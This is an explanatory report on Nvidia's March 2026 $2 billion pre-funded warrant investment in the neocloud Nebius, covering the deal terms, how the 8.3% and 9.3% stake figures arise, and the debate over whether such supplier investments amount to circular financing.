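# Nvidia's March 2026 investment in Nebius and the concern about circular financing

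## The deal and the terms needed to discuss it

On 11 March 2026 Nvidia, the American company whose chips do most of the world's AI computing, invested $2 billion in Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam. Nebius buys Nvidia's chips, installs them in data centres and rents out the computing power. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in Nebius for New Data Center Deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia "continues to pour money into companies that buy its chips". Critics call this pattern of a supplier investing in its own customers circular financing.

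Circular financing is a concern because investors treat Nvidia's sales as a measure of demand for AI computing. If some buyers are spending money that came from Nvidia, that measure is inaccurate, and outsiders can't easily tell by how much. Whether the Nebius stake distorts it depends first on exactly what Nvidia bought and what Nebius promised in return.

### Nvidia, Nebius and the neoclouds

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video-game images, which requires doing many small calculations at once. Neural networks also require this kind of calculation. Nvidia now sells most of its GPUs inside larger systems, along with central processors, networking gear and software. Many of these systems go to the hyperscalers, the few very large cloud operators such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta.

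Others go to neoclouds, young cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nebius and its larger rival CoreWeave are examples. A neocloud finds a site with enough electricity, buys thousands of GPUs (often with borrowed money), wires them into clusters and rents them out by the hour or under multi-year contracts. An ordinary cloud company sells storage, databases and office software to every kind of business. Neoclouds mostly serve technology companies and tailor their capacity to AI, according to a Reuters report in The Manila Times, *Nvidia to invest $2 billion in neocloud Nebius* (2026). Some of their biggest customers are hyperscalers. These companies run their own clouds, but a late-2025 news report on LexisNexis described even Microsoft and Amazon as short of capacity.

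A neocloud pays for chips, buildings and power equipment long before it collects rent on them. Nebius's capital expenditure, its spending on long-lived assets of this kind, was $2.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, up from $416 million a year earlier, The Manila Times reported. A company growing this fast needs outside money almost constantly.

The Moscow Times (2026), in *Nvidia Reveals 9.3% Stake in AI Cloud Firm Nebius*, describes Nebius as the "former parent company of Russia's Yandex", the internet group that runs Russia's leading search engine. The parent, Yandex N.V., was a Dutch company listed on the Nasdaq exchange in New York. Nasdaq halted trading in its shares in February 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In July 2024 the parent finished selling its Russian businesses to a group of Russian investors. It kept a few operations outside Russia, including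 a data centre in Finland, and took the name Nebius Group. Trading resumed that October. Arkady Volozh, a co-founder of Yandex, is the chief executive.

Nebius kept a varied set of businesses after the split. In its results for the first quarter of 2026, Nebius (2026) listed a self-driving vehicle developer (Avride), an education company that retrains people for technology jobs (TripleTen) and stakes in two other firms, ClickHouse and Toloka. Almost all of its revenue, though, now comes from AI cloud services. Yicai's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026), a Chinese business-news item on the third-quarter results, put total revenue at $981 million and AI cloud revenue at $974 million. Total revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was $146.1 million.

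Nvidia already owned shares in Nebius before the March 2026 investment. In December 2024, two months after trading resumed, Nebius raised $700 million by selling new shares to a group of investors at $21 each. Nvidia bought about 1.19 million of them for roughly $25 million, which gave it about half a percent of the company. 13Foresight, a site that tracks the public lists of shares that large investors must file with American regulators each quarter, shows Nebius on Nvidia's list from the fourth quarter of 2024 onwards. This earlier stake accounts for part of a number that confused people in July 2026.

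### What Nvidia bought

News reports generally described the March deal as a purchase of shares. Strictly, Nvidia bought a pre-funded warrant.

A warrant is a right to buy shares from a company at a fixed price. The holder of an ordinary warrant pays little or nothing up front and most of the price only when taking the shares, so it can choose not to buy if the share price falls. A pre-funded warrant requires almost the whole price on the first day, and the holder can take the shares later for a token sum.

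Nebius' *Form 6-K* (2026), a notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) dated the day of the deal, sets out the terms. The price of the warrant was "approximately $2 billion". It gives Nvidia the right to buy 21,065,936 Class A ordinary shares at an exercise price of $0.0001 each, or about $2,107 for all of them.

Nebius gave no price per share in the body of that notice. The figure of $94.94 comes from The Manila Times, which attributed it to an SEC filing, and it is easy to check:

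21,065,936 × $94.94 = $1,999,999,964

That is $36 short of $2 billion, evidently because the two companies agreed on the round sum, divided it by the price per share and dropped the leftover fraction of a share. Nvidia paid close to the market price, roughly 1.5% less than Nebius shares cost the day before the announcement. The shares rose 13.8% to $109.72 on the news, which implies a previous price of about $96.40.

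The funding is very favorable to Nebius, which pays no interest on the money and never has to repay it. Nebius also received the money at once. Morgan Lewis (2026), the law firm that advised Nebius, wrote on 11 March that Nvidia "has invested" the $2 billion. The disadvantage is for the other shareholders, who will own a smaller share of the company once Nvidia takes its shares. Nebius can either issue new shares or use its treasury shares, of which it had 68 million Class A shares at the end of March.

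The Next Web (2026) called the deal "not a straightforward equity purchase". This is legally correct, because the warrant gives Nvidia no votes until Nvidia exercises it. Investors often choose this form to delay crossing an ownership threshold or to wait for a regulator's approval, though Nebius gave no reason for it in the 6-K. Holding the warrant differs little economically from owning shares, because Nvidia has already paid, the warrant does not expire until it is fully exercised, and its value moves with the share price.

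Nvidia also accepted a six-month lock-up, during which it could not sell, pledge or otherwise dispose of the warrant or the shares it covers without Nebius's written consent. The lock-up ended on 11 September 2026. Resale in the United States remains restricted because the companies did not register the warrant or the shares with the SEC. Nvidia can resell them there only after registration or under an exemption.

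With the investment, the companies announced a partnership in a joint press release, which Nebius attached to the notice. Much of the partnership concerns engineering. Nvidia will help design Nebius's "AI factories" (its name for data centres built around AI), review the designs, and supply early hardware samples and software for monitoring GPU health. The two companies will also work together on software for inference, which means running a finished AI model to answer users rather than training it.

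The most commercially important part of the deal is early access to new hardware. Nebius is to be an early adopter of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of GPUs, along with the Vera central processor and the BlueField storage systems. When the deal was announced, the newest Nvidia GPUs that Nebius offered customers were from the previous generation, Blackwell. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia invests $2B in AI cloud operator Nebius* (2026) describes Rubin as ten times more cost-efficient at inference. Getting these chips before competitors could be worth a lot to a company that rents out chips by the hour, apart from the cash.

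The number that drew the most attention was the target of more than 5 gigawatts of Nvidia systems by the end of 2030. The industry measures data centres in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power, because electricity so often limits them. Five gigawatts would supply roughly four million American homes. The companies listed the target among their forward-looking statements, the legal label for plans that may not happen, and attached no order, price or delivery schedule to it.

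### Whether Nebius must spend the money on chips

The published terms do not require Nebius to spend Nvidia's investment on Nvidia products. Nebius wrote in its 6-K that it "intends to use" the net proceeds to develop its AI cloud and to build greenfield data centres, which are new ones on undeveloped sites. Both purposes could involve substantial spending on land, concrete, transformers and cooling. Nebius mentioned no obligation to buy a given number of chips or to spend a particular share of the $2 billion with Nvidia, and no penalty for buying from another supplier.

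The 6-K contains no purchase commitment, but it is only a summary, so this is weaker evidence than the absence of one from the full contract would be. Its only exhibit is the press release. The full securities purchase agreement is not attached, and neither is any detailed contract behind the partnership. A purchase commitment could in principle be in a document that neither company has published, though there is no positive evidence of one.

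The other, practical reason is that Nebius hardly needs an obligation to buy from Nvidia. Its core business is already renting out Nvidia GPUs, and in the press release the companies describe a plan to deploy "multiple generations" of Nvidia infrastructure across its platform. Although Nebius is legally free to spend the cash elsewhere, a good part of its budget was going to Nvidia anyway.

The stake also gives Nvidia little power over Nebius's decisions. Nebius has two classes of shares, and each Class B share carries ten votes. Based on the share counts of 31 March, Nvidia would hold about 4% of the votes even after exercising the whole warrant. Its leverage comes from supplying hardware that Nebius cannot easily do without.

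### Why the stake was 8.3% in March and 9.3% in July

In March, news reports gave Nvidia's stake as about 8.3%. In July, Nvidia disclosed a stake of 9.3%, or 22.26 million shares, in a filing with the SEC. That total consists of the 21.07 million warrant shares and the about 1.19 million shares Nvidia already held in December 2024, so Nvidia had not bought more, although The Moscow Times presented the disclosure as a sign of its "deepening commitment". A second $2 billion investment at July's share price would have added about ten million shares to the total.

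The percentage changed because the two figures are calculated slightly differently. The March figure matches the warrant shares alone, divided by all Nebius shares of both classes. The July figure follows the SEC's rule on beneficial ownership, under which an investor counts the shares it already holds plus any it has the right to acquire within 60 days. The investor also includes those not-yet-acquired shares in the total it divides by. The rule applies to one class of shares at a time, here Class A, so the calculation excludes the 33.5 million Class B shares.

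Using Nebius's share counts at 31 March 2026, the steps look like this:

| What counts as Nvidia's | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant shares only (21.07 million) | All shares outstanding (253.9 million) | 8.3% |
| Warrant shares plus the 2024 shares (22.26 million) | All shares outstanding (253.9 million) | 8.8% |
| Warrant shares plus the 2024 shares (22.26 million) | Class A shares plus warrant shares (241.5 million) | 9.2% |

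A slightly lower count of Class A shares than at the end of March would explain the last tenth of a point. So the old shares account for about half of the increase, and the denominator set by the rule accounts for the rest.

The rule may also explain why the disclosure came in July. If the warrant shares had counted from the day of the deal, Nvidia would have passed the 5% reporting threshold in March. In the 6-K, Nebius described the warrant as exercisable from the date of issue, but "subject to certain conditions" that it did not list. TechSpot reported that Nvidia could not exercise it until 11 September. If so, the 60-day window opened on 13 July. A passive investor that crosses 5% has five business days to file, so the deadline would have been Monday 20 July, the morning Nebius shares rose on the news. This explanation is an inference from the dates, which fit it rather well.

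Nvidia's stake looks much smaller than it is on a different SEC form, Form 13F, where large investors list their holdings of US-traded shares each quarter. The form excludes private warrants, so Nvidia's filing for the end of June put its Nebius holding at $329 million, as TechSpot noted. That is equivalent to 1.19 million shares at about $276 each and omits nearly 95% of Nvidia's position.

The documents show that in July Nvidia held a fully paid warrant and the small block of shares from 2024. Both the June list and the July filing came before the lock-up ended, so they don't show whether Nvidia has since exercised the warrant or sold any of it. If Nvidia exercised the warrant, the number of shares on the quarterly list would rise from about 1.2 million to about 22.3 million. A private sale of the warrant would not appear on that list, though Nvidia would eventually have to amend its July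 filing.

### Circular financing, vendor financing and round-tripping

People arguing about the Nebius deal use these terms loosely, sometimes as synonyms, but the terms describe quite different conduct, and one of them is an accusation of fraud.

Vendor financing is credit or other funding that a seller gives a buyer to purchase the seller's products. For example, a tractor maker might lend a farmer the $100,000 price of a tractor, which she repays over five harvests. The practice is old and lawful, and carmakers use it routinely. If a bad harvest leaves her unable to repay, the tractor maker loses both the money it lent and her next purchase. Vendor financing becomes deceptive if the seller reports sales for which it does not expect to be paid, or hides how many of its customers depend on its loans.

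Circular financing, which includes vendor financing, is any arrangement in which a company funds or guarantees a firm that then buys from it. The funding need not be a loan or depend on a purchase. Suppose an oven maker pays $1 million for a tenth of a bakery chain, which then opens new shops and spends $600,000 on that maker's ovens. The oven maker records the $1 million as an investment, which is an asset, and the $600,000 as revenue. Part of the cash it invested has come back as sales, so its reported revenue is higher than it would otherwise have been.

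None of that is unlawful if the price was fair, the ovens are real and the companies disclose what they did, but it can still mislead investors. An investor who sees oven sales climbing may conclude that the public is eating more bread, when the oven maker's own money paid for some of the growth. The arrangement works out well if the new shops find customers. If they don't, the oven maker loses orders and its stake in the bakery becomes worthless.

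Round-tripping means moving money out and back through sales without economic substance, to inflate reported revenue. For example, a software firm pays a friendly company $5 million for consulting work that nobody does, and the friendly company spends the money on the firm's software licences, which it never installs. The software firm has its cash back and reports $5 million of new sales. A firm that knowingly presents such sales to investors as genuine business is committing fraud, even if both transactions are fully documented.

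The Nebius deal fits the definition of circular financing fairly easily, since Nvidia funded a company that buys its chips. It is not vendor financing like the tractor maker's, because Nebius has nothing to repay and the published terms don't require it to buy anything. Calling it round-tripping would require evidence of sham sales, and the known facts suggest the sales are real. Nvidia received a stake at close to the market price, and the two companies announced the deal the same day. Nebius uses the chips it buys to serve customers, whose payments made up nearly all of its $981 million of revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

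## What analysts, investors and Nvidia have said about the pattern

Most published criticism of the Nebius deal concerns how investors should interpret real sales, and little of it alleges fraud. Commentators tend to conflate four claims: that Nvidia's investments fund purchases of its own products, that they inflate the valuations of the customers who receive them, that they leave Nvidia with exposure outsiders can't easily see, and that they make demand look more certain than it is. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the rest. Many of the people making or responding to them stand to gain or lose money.

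### The coverage in March 2026

The first reports on the deal mentioned criticism without naming any critics. The Reuters report in The Manila Times said Nvidia's investments in its customers were "raising concerns about circular deals". Quartz, a business-news site, attributed to "critics" the view that a few AI companies finance one another's construction and then cite those commitments as evidence of lasting demand. Bloomberg's reporters made the point themselves in their remark about Nvidia pouring money into companies that buy its chips.

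The most detailed criticism that day came from Khan (2026), a journalist writing for the investment-news site Invezz. *How Nvidia's $2 billion investment may 'backfire' on Nebius stock* described a "synthetic demand loop" in which Nvidia supplies the capital that Nebius uses to buy Nvidia's chips. Khan cited unnamed skeptics who saw the investment as a subsidy. Nvidia has a reason to fund cloud companies that will keep buying its chips, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all developing their own.

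Some of Khan's argument goes beyond the known facts. He treated "circular deal" and "round-tripping" as synonyms and defined both as a customer "immediately" spending a supplier's capital on that supplier's hardware. Nebius's published terms do not require this. He also wrote that the investment locks Nebius into Nvidia's hardware for the next decade, though the companies announced no exclusivity.

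Neither company's chief executive addressed the criticism in the statements Quartz published. Nvidia's Jensen Huang spoke of "incredible compute demand", and Nebius's Arkady Volozh described his company as "built for AI since day one".

In June, Beth Kindig of the I/O Fund, which sells stock research to investors, wrote in *Nvidia, CoreWeave, and Nebius* that circular financing at the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius was "raising some red flags". She listed it alongside their debts and losses, but also credited both companies with very large orders from hyperscalers.

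### The argument in 2025 and Nvidia's memo

The phrase "circular financing" was already in use about a year before the Nebius deal. *Inside the murky new AI chip economy*, a Financial Times commentary that FT Chinese had online by February 2025, used it in discussing neoclouds that borrow against their chips. The newspaper warned that the pattern could inflate Nvidia's earnings and suggested that Nvidia separate its commercial interests more clearly from its venture investments.

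Wall Street analysts also commented on the pattern in September 2025, when Nvidia announced a $100 billion investment in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Kahn (2025) collected their reactions for Fortune in *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein Research told clients that the deal would "clearly fuel 'circular' concerns", which is more a forecast of how other investors would react than a complaint. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global Securities was harsher and called such deals emblematic of "bubble-like behavior".

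That autumn, Goldman Sachs named "the increasing circularity of the AI ecosystem" as one reason for renewed worries about a bubble, Quartz reported. In August 2026, the bank became one of six financial firms working with Nvidia to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), so it now also has an interest in that fundraising succeeding.

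The two best-known critics were betting against Nvidia's shares. Michael Burry, who predicted the collapse of the American housing market in 2008, had disclosed large holdings of put options, which gain value when a share price falls. Jim Chanos, who spotted trouble at the energy company Enron before it failed in 2001, also had a short position through options, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia Rebuts Claims the Ghost of Enron Haunts Its AI Surge* (2025). Burry later closed his hedge fund, preferring to make such bets privately, so outsiders can't easily tell what he holds now. Chanos had been comparing the leading AI companies with the telecom-equipment makers Cisco and Lucent since at least June 2025, when Fortune (2025) covered his remarks.

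Nvidia answered its critics over the weekend of 22 November 2025 with a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts. Nvidia cited Burry's X account first among the sources of the claims it was rebutting, according to a Reuters report in The American Bazaar. Nvidia also replied to a viral Substack essay by Shanaka Anslem Perera, who alleged a $610 billion fraud.

Ed Zitron's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*, published in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, found that Perera's essay had attributed statements about Nvidia to the electronics distributor Arrow. Arrow had said nothing about Nvidia on its earnings call or in its filings. The Verge's *Nvidia's 'I'm Not Enron' memo has people asking a lot of questions* also found "no credible reason" to believe that Nvidia was committing fraud.

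In the part of the memo that matters for Nebius, Nvidia said it "does not rely on vendor financing arrangements to grow revenue", according to Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes*. Its main evidence was that its customers paid within 53 days, whereas buyers in a typical vendor-financing deal repay the seller over years. Nvidia also argued that its investments in customers were small compared with its sales, according to an automated news summary, AllMind AI's *Nvidia hits back at short seller as leaked memo goes public*.

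Prompt payment is good evidence that Nvidia was not lending its customers the money to buy its chips. But it doesn't show where the customers got the money, since Nebius could pay an invoice within 53 days using cash that Nvidia had invested in it.

Burry stood by his analysis the following Monday, as Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025) reported. By August 2026, Nvidia was also waiting slightly longer to be paid. It then reported 60 days of sales outstanding, a standard measure of that wait, and explained that it had given certain investment-grade customers (those with strong credit ratings) more time to pay for large orders.

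### Whether Nvidia is buying its own sales

Chanos told Yahoo Finance in November 2025 that Nvidia was "putting money into money-losing companies" so that they would order its chips.

NewStreet Research, a Wall Street research firm, had already estimated that every $10 billion Nvidia invested in OpenAI would lead to $35 billion of GPU purchases or lease payments, Kahn reported. OpenAI would have to find at least $25 billion of that elsewhere, which supports Nvidia's reply that its customers raise most of their money from others. But if OpenAI could not have raised that $25 billion without Nvidia, the investment produced sales worth several times its own size, and comparing Nvidia's investments with its total sales understates their effect.

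In January 2026, after Nvidia put another $2 billion into CoreWeave, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang defended the company's stakes as a small fraction of the capital that the AI build-out needs, according to AllMind AI's *Angry Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says*.

The economics writer Noah Smith offered a different defence in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (2025), an essay that Asia Times republished. He compared the deals with General Motors lending people the money to buy its cars, which nobody objects to because people want the cars. Smith thought the AI deals were closer to this than to round-tripping. By his comparison, whether the deals are a problem depends on whether the buyers have a use for the chips, and so on end demand.

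Nvidia's defence had changed by the earnings call of 26 August 2026. Colette Kress, then chief financial officer, raised the subject herself: "we know some will call this circular financing. We see it differently." She said Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI labs, which she called a small fraction of its expected free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure). She expected the labs that Nvidia supports with its balance sheet to contribute about a quarter of its business in the following year, and the rest to come from investment-grade customers or customers backed by one.

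These labs account for a quarter of Nvidia's business, but they also have paying users and other investors, so Nvidia doesn't necessarily pay for a quarter of its own sales. Still, it has become harder to argue, as the reply of November 2025 did, that the sums are small compared with sales. Some of the support also comes with conditions that the published Nebius terms lack. OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment at a data centre in Ohio in return for Nvidia's guarantee, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

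Kress gave a separate answer about neoclouds. Nvidia had begun guaranteeing some of them a minimum revenue on part of a data centre's capacity, in exchange for a share of what they earn above that minimum. "We're not making loans", she said, because outside lenders still judge each project for themselves. She added that Nvidia gets paid twice, first for the hardware and then from the rent. The business is attractive if customers rent the capacity, but Nvidia owes the guaranteed minimum if they don't.

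### Whether the money inflates customers' valuations

Todd Castagno of Morgan Stanley warned in late 2025 that circular deals can inflate demand and valuations without creating economic value, Quartz reported. Khan applied the idea to Nebius, whose shares were trading at about 45 times sales. He thought investors might really be paying for a business that resold Nvidia's hardware.

In the process they have in mind, Nvidia buys a stake, other investors take this as a sign of quality, and the share price rises. The neocloud can then sell new shares at the higher price, and Nvidia's stake is worth more.

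Nebius's shares fit this pattern on 11 March. They rose 13.8%, adding about $3.4 billion to the company's market value, more than Nvidia had invested. Some of the rise may have reflected enthusiasm for Nvidia's name, but the cash and early access to Rubin chips were also valuable to shareholders. The price move alone can't show how much each contributed.

Nvidia has mostly answered by predicting good returns. In August 2026 Huang told analysts that his only regret about AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic was not having invested "more and sooner". His remark has little bearing on whether the market overvalues a neocloud.

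The case of Firmus, an Australian neocloud, is more informative because Nvidia's backing was not enough to make professional investors accept the price. Nvidia was already a shareholder when Firmus tried to list on the stock market in October 2026 at a value of about $30 billion. Firmus withdrew after failing to win over enough global investors. John Pearce, who runs the investments of one of Australia's largest pension funds, found the story compelling but stayed out because of the valuation, according to *Huang*, a report for The Next Web (Dina, 2026).

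### Whether Nvidia's exposure is hard to see

In September 2025 Kahn gave two reasons why outsiders struggle to add up Nvidia's involvement. Many of its deals are too small on their own for Nvidia to have to report them, even if they matter together. The deals also overlap. For example, Nvidia may invest in an AI lab that rents computing power from a neocloud, while also owning part of that neocloud and selling it chips.

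By the summer of 2026 critics were more concerned with guarantees. On 12 August, IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026), a post on an engineering society's blog, criticised "opaque commitments and financial engineering". Two weeks later Burry pointed to Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's Ohio data centre and accused the market of "whistling past the graveyard", as Benzinga's *Michael Burry Points to Nvidia's $105B OpenAI Guarantee* (2026) reported.

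Burry found that guarantee in Nvidia's own quarterly report. Nvidia had described its reporting as "complete and transparent" in its 2025 memo. On the August call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America thanked the company for listing its commitments, which he said added up to about $500 billion. Kress replied that part of this was supply commitments, meaning orders for what Nvidia needs to build its own products. The figures were available to anyone who knew where to look, but the total combined ordinary purchasing with support for customers.

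Nebius is a good example of the difficulty. In November, Fortune's *'That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Nvidia held about $329 million of Nebius shares at the end of June. That is the Form 13F figure, which leaves out the warrant. Nvidia had already disclosed the larger stake in July.

Financial Times' *Nvidia's chips may be novel, but its 'circular financing' isn't* (2026) describes vendor financing as a "double blow" when it fails, because the supplier loses both its money and a customer. Guarantees are riskier than shares because a shareholder can lose only what it paid, which for the Nebius warrant is $2 billion, while a guarantor may have to take on a customer's debts. Yet the newspaper called this "a distant worry" for Nvidia, which has $80 billion in liquid assets and generates about $200 billion a year in cash from its operations.

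Kress made a related argument in August, saying that Nvidia's risk was limited because its systems can run almost any AI model, so another customer could take them over if the first one failed. That works well for a single bankruptcy but would help much less if many customers were in trouble at once, because few others could take the systems.

### Whether demand looks more certain than it is

The last and broadest claim, that the industry may be building more AI capacity than it needs, has come from people with very different interests. Burry wrote in November 2025 that the AI market had "catastrophically overbuilt supply and nowhere near enough demand". Chanos worried that in 2027 and 2028 companies might find they had ordered more capacity than they needed and begin to cancel orders.

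Nine months later, in August 2026, Nvidia's results did not show the glut that Burry described. Quarterly revenue was $96 billion, more than double the figure a year before. Kress said that customers' forecasts implied another doubling in the following year, but that Nvidia expected to grow by only about 70% because it could not get enough components. She also said that cloud companies were using all of their Nvidia systems. Dan Ives, a partner at Yorkville Ives who has long been enthusiastic about AI stocks, told Fortune (2026) that the outlook "speaks to the massive demand" for Nvidia's products. Chanos's warning is about future years, so these results can't confirm or refute it.

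In October, The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* added up Nvidia's investments in and guarantees for neoclouds and other large customers, and called Nvidia "something of a central bank" that was "backstopping customers and demand". A central bank lends to sound banks when nobody else will, which stops a panic but also makes it harder to tell which banks are sound. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says it may not invest further in OpenAI* also mentions the label "Central Bank of AI".

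Unlike a central bank, Nvidia sells the product that its borrowers buy. Ian Fogg of the research firm CCS Insight made a similar point in September, in The Next Web's *Nvidia now holds $99bn in shares*. He said equity investments help companies innovate but also give Nvidia some influence over whether they innovate in ways that suit its technology.

Huang replied to the doubts on 22 October 2026, three weeks before he resigned. He told CNBC that demand for neoclouds was "off the charts", Dina reported. According to DoNews' *Neocloud这堵快塌的墙，黄仁勋扶，马斯克推* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, he said a shortage of working capital was holding neoclouds back but they would eventually solve their financing problems. Investors were less confident. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and their rival IREN fell by 15 to 20% within a week, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (23 October 2026).

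Elon Musk was much gloomier. In a 25 October post quoted in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026), he wrote that debt markets had almost entirely stopped lending to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres, and he predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds. Musk is not a neutral observer, because his company SpaceX competes with neoclouds for chips and loans. He noted in the same post that SpaceX had just borrowed $40 billion to buy GPUs.

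Huang and the critics both accept that neoclouds want more chips than they can finance by themselves. In August, Kress similarly described the AI labs as growing faster than their "balance sheets and credit profiles can support". Nvidia and the critics disagree about why lenders hold back. In Nvidia's view, these are young companies with real customers and short credit histories, and its support covers the gap until they mature. IEEE ComSoc concluded that lenders would not need Nvidia's involvement if the projects had proven cash flows and lasting collateral.

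Nobody can tell from a long order book which of these views is right, because orders from a neocloud spending investors' money add to demand in Nvidia's figures just as orders from one with paying tenants do. It would be far more useful to know who rents the finished capacity and whose money they use.

### The change of chief executive

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and Kress became interim chief executive. Gioino linked his departure to a board investigation into an extramarital affair, so it was not in itself a verdict on the financing. It did make people wonder how dependable Nvidia's support would be without him.

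Joe Kaiser, the founder of Switchyard Partners and an investor in AI infrastructure, told Gioino that lenders charge neoclouds less because Nvidia backs them. He said the neoclouds would be at risk if those lenders decided that a guarantee from Nvidia was worth less than it had been a week earlier. Fortune's headline left out that condition. Nebius shares fell 16% that day, but the company had also published a weak full-year forecast, so Huang's exit explains at most part of the drop.

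Kress seems more cautious than Huang was. According to *'I don't even need you guys'* (Dina, 16 November 2026), the Wall Street Journal expected her to rein in the financing and reported that Huang had already begun to pull back. Huxiu's *黄仁勋刚下台，新CEO就做了一个违背祖训的决定* (2026) described a tense meeting in August. Kress had worried that the deals tied Nvidia too closely to its customers, and Huang, though he was starting to have doubts himself, compared her to a deer in the headlights in front of other executives. If that account is right, Kress was defending the policy in public that month while questioning its scale in private.

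Her first statements as interim chief were about the conditions for guarantees. Technopolis News reported that in the week of Nvidia's results on 17 November, she said the guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio site would take effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way. Huxiu added that the guarantees lapse if construction runs late, and that Nvidia would in future support only leading companies with sound finances. That limit could exclude many neoclouds, but it would not affect the Nebius warrant, which Nvidia paid for in March.

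By then, discussion of circular financing had spread well beyond stock analysts and short sellers. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr mentioned it in a speech on 16 November (Roach, 2026, *Meet Your Overlords*). On 24 November the broadcaster CNA published a commentary by Rana Foroohar of the Financial Times, *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* (2026), and introduced it by asking what would happen if the "Jenga tower" of Nvidia's vendor financing collapsed. The term "vendor financing" fits Nvidia's guarantees better than its Nebius stake, because under a guarantee Nvidia could end up paying its customers' bills.

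## Whether the $2 billion comes back to Nvidia as chip sales

Some of Nvidia's $2 billion almost certainly came back to it as chip sales, since chips and the equipment around them are the largest cost of an AI data centre. The amount is small compared with the rest of either company's business. Even if Nebius had spent all of it on Nvidia's products, that would have made up only 1.7% of the $115.8 billion in revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter ended 25 October 2026. It is harder to tell whether Nvidia would have made those sales without investing.

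### The path of the cash

The $2 billion went into Nebius's treasury, along with money from lenders, other shareholders and customers. Nebius has said in broad terms how it intends to use the proceeds, but because it pays its bills from one pool of cash, it can't really show which purchases Nvidia's money funded.

Nebius's capital expenditure was $7.30 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $15.43 billion over the first nine months, according to the Russian-language trade site ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026). At the third-quarter rate, Nebius would spend $2 billion in 25 days. It had forecast spending of $20 to $25 billion for 2026 but later expected about $27 billion, which leaves roughly $11.6 billion for the last three months. Its forecast for 2027 is $40 to $45 billion.

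This money goes to landowners, builders, makers of electrical and cooling equipment, and server makers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) estimate how the cost of a new AI data centre divides among these recipients. They base their estimate on Nvidia's NVL72 rack, a cabinet that holds 72 GPUs and 36 central processors. Each rack costs about $3 million, and the data centre around it adds $1.5 million. The last column below applies their proportions to Nvidia's $2 billion.

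| Item | Cost per rack | Share of total | Share of $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server rack | $3.00 million | 67% | $1.33 billion |
| Electrical systems | $0.53 million | 12% | $0.24 billion |
| Cooling | $0.38 million | 8% | $0.17 billion |
| Building | $0.24 million | 5% | $0.11 billion |
| Other | $0.24 million | 5% | $0.11 billion |
| Land | $0.12 million | 3% | $0.05 billion |

On these figures, a third of the money goes to companies other than Nvidia before anyone buys a chip. The estimate is for American sites and assumes that the data centre buys its electricity. A company that built its own power plant would spend a larger share on things other than Nvidia's chips.

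Some of what Nebius pays for a rack also goes to other companies, because Nvidia does not make all of it. Carpinelli and colleagues write that packaged GPUs go to server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Hewlett Packard, which combine them with networking, mechanical and cooling parts. The $3 million is the price of the finished rack, so it includes these parts and the server maker's profit. The economists did not estimate how much of it goes to Nvidia. Nvidia also sells networking gear that links racks, and some of that could fall under "other" in the table. Still, two-thirds is a reasonable ceiling for Nvidia's share when Nebius builds the whole data centre.

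The ceiling is higher where Nebius rents space for its servers in another company's building, an arrangement called colocation. The landlord pays for the land, building, electrical systems and cooling, and Nebius pays rent over several years. Removing those four items from the table leaves $3.24 million per rack, of which the rack itself is 93%. But Nebius said it would use Nvidia's money partly for greenfield data centres, where it has to pay for much more than servers.

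Prompt payment is also weaker evidence for Nvidia's case if Nebius buys its racks from a server maker. The server maker then pays Nvidia's invoice within 53 days, so the figure reflects how promptly the server maker pays more than Nebius's finances.

Nvidia also does not keep all the money it receives from chip sales. It pays manufacturers, such as TSMC in Taiwan, to make the chips it designs, and it buys memory from other companies. Its gross margin in the October quarter was 74.8%, so direct costs were about a quarter of its revenue. If Nvidia received the whole $1.33 billion in the table, it would keep about $1 billion after those costs.

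### How much of either company's business this could be

The simplest upper bound assumes that Nebius spends the entire $2 billion on Nvidia's products. This is an extreme assumption, but Nebius's budget is large enough to allow it. If Nebius spends two-thirds of its $27 billion of capital expenditure for 2026 on server racks, that comes to $18 billion, nine times what Nvidia invested.

The table below compares this upper bound with the estimate from the Bank of Italy economists' proportions.

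| Compared with | All $2 billion buys Nvidia products | Two-thirds does ($1.33 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius's capital expenditure, 2026 forecast ($27 billion) | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Nebius's capital expenditure, 2027 forecast ($40–45 billion) | 4.4–5.0% | 3.0–3.3% |
| Nvidia's revenue, quarter of the deal ($81.6 billion) | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| Nvidia's revenue, October quarter ($115.8 billion) | 1.7% | 1.2% |
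| Nvidia's revenue, nine months to October ($293.6 billion) | 0.7% | 0.5% |

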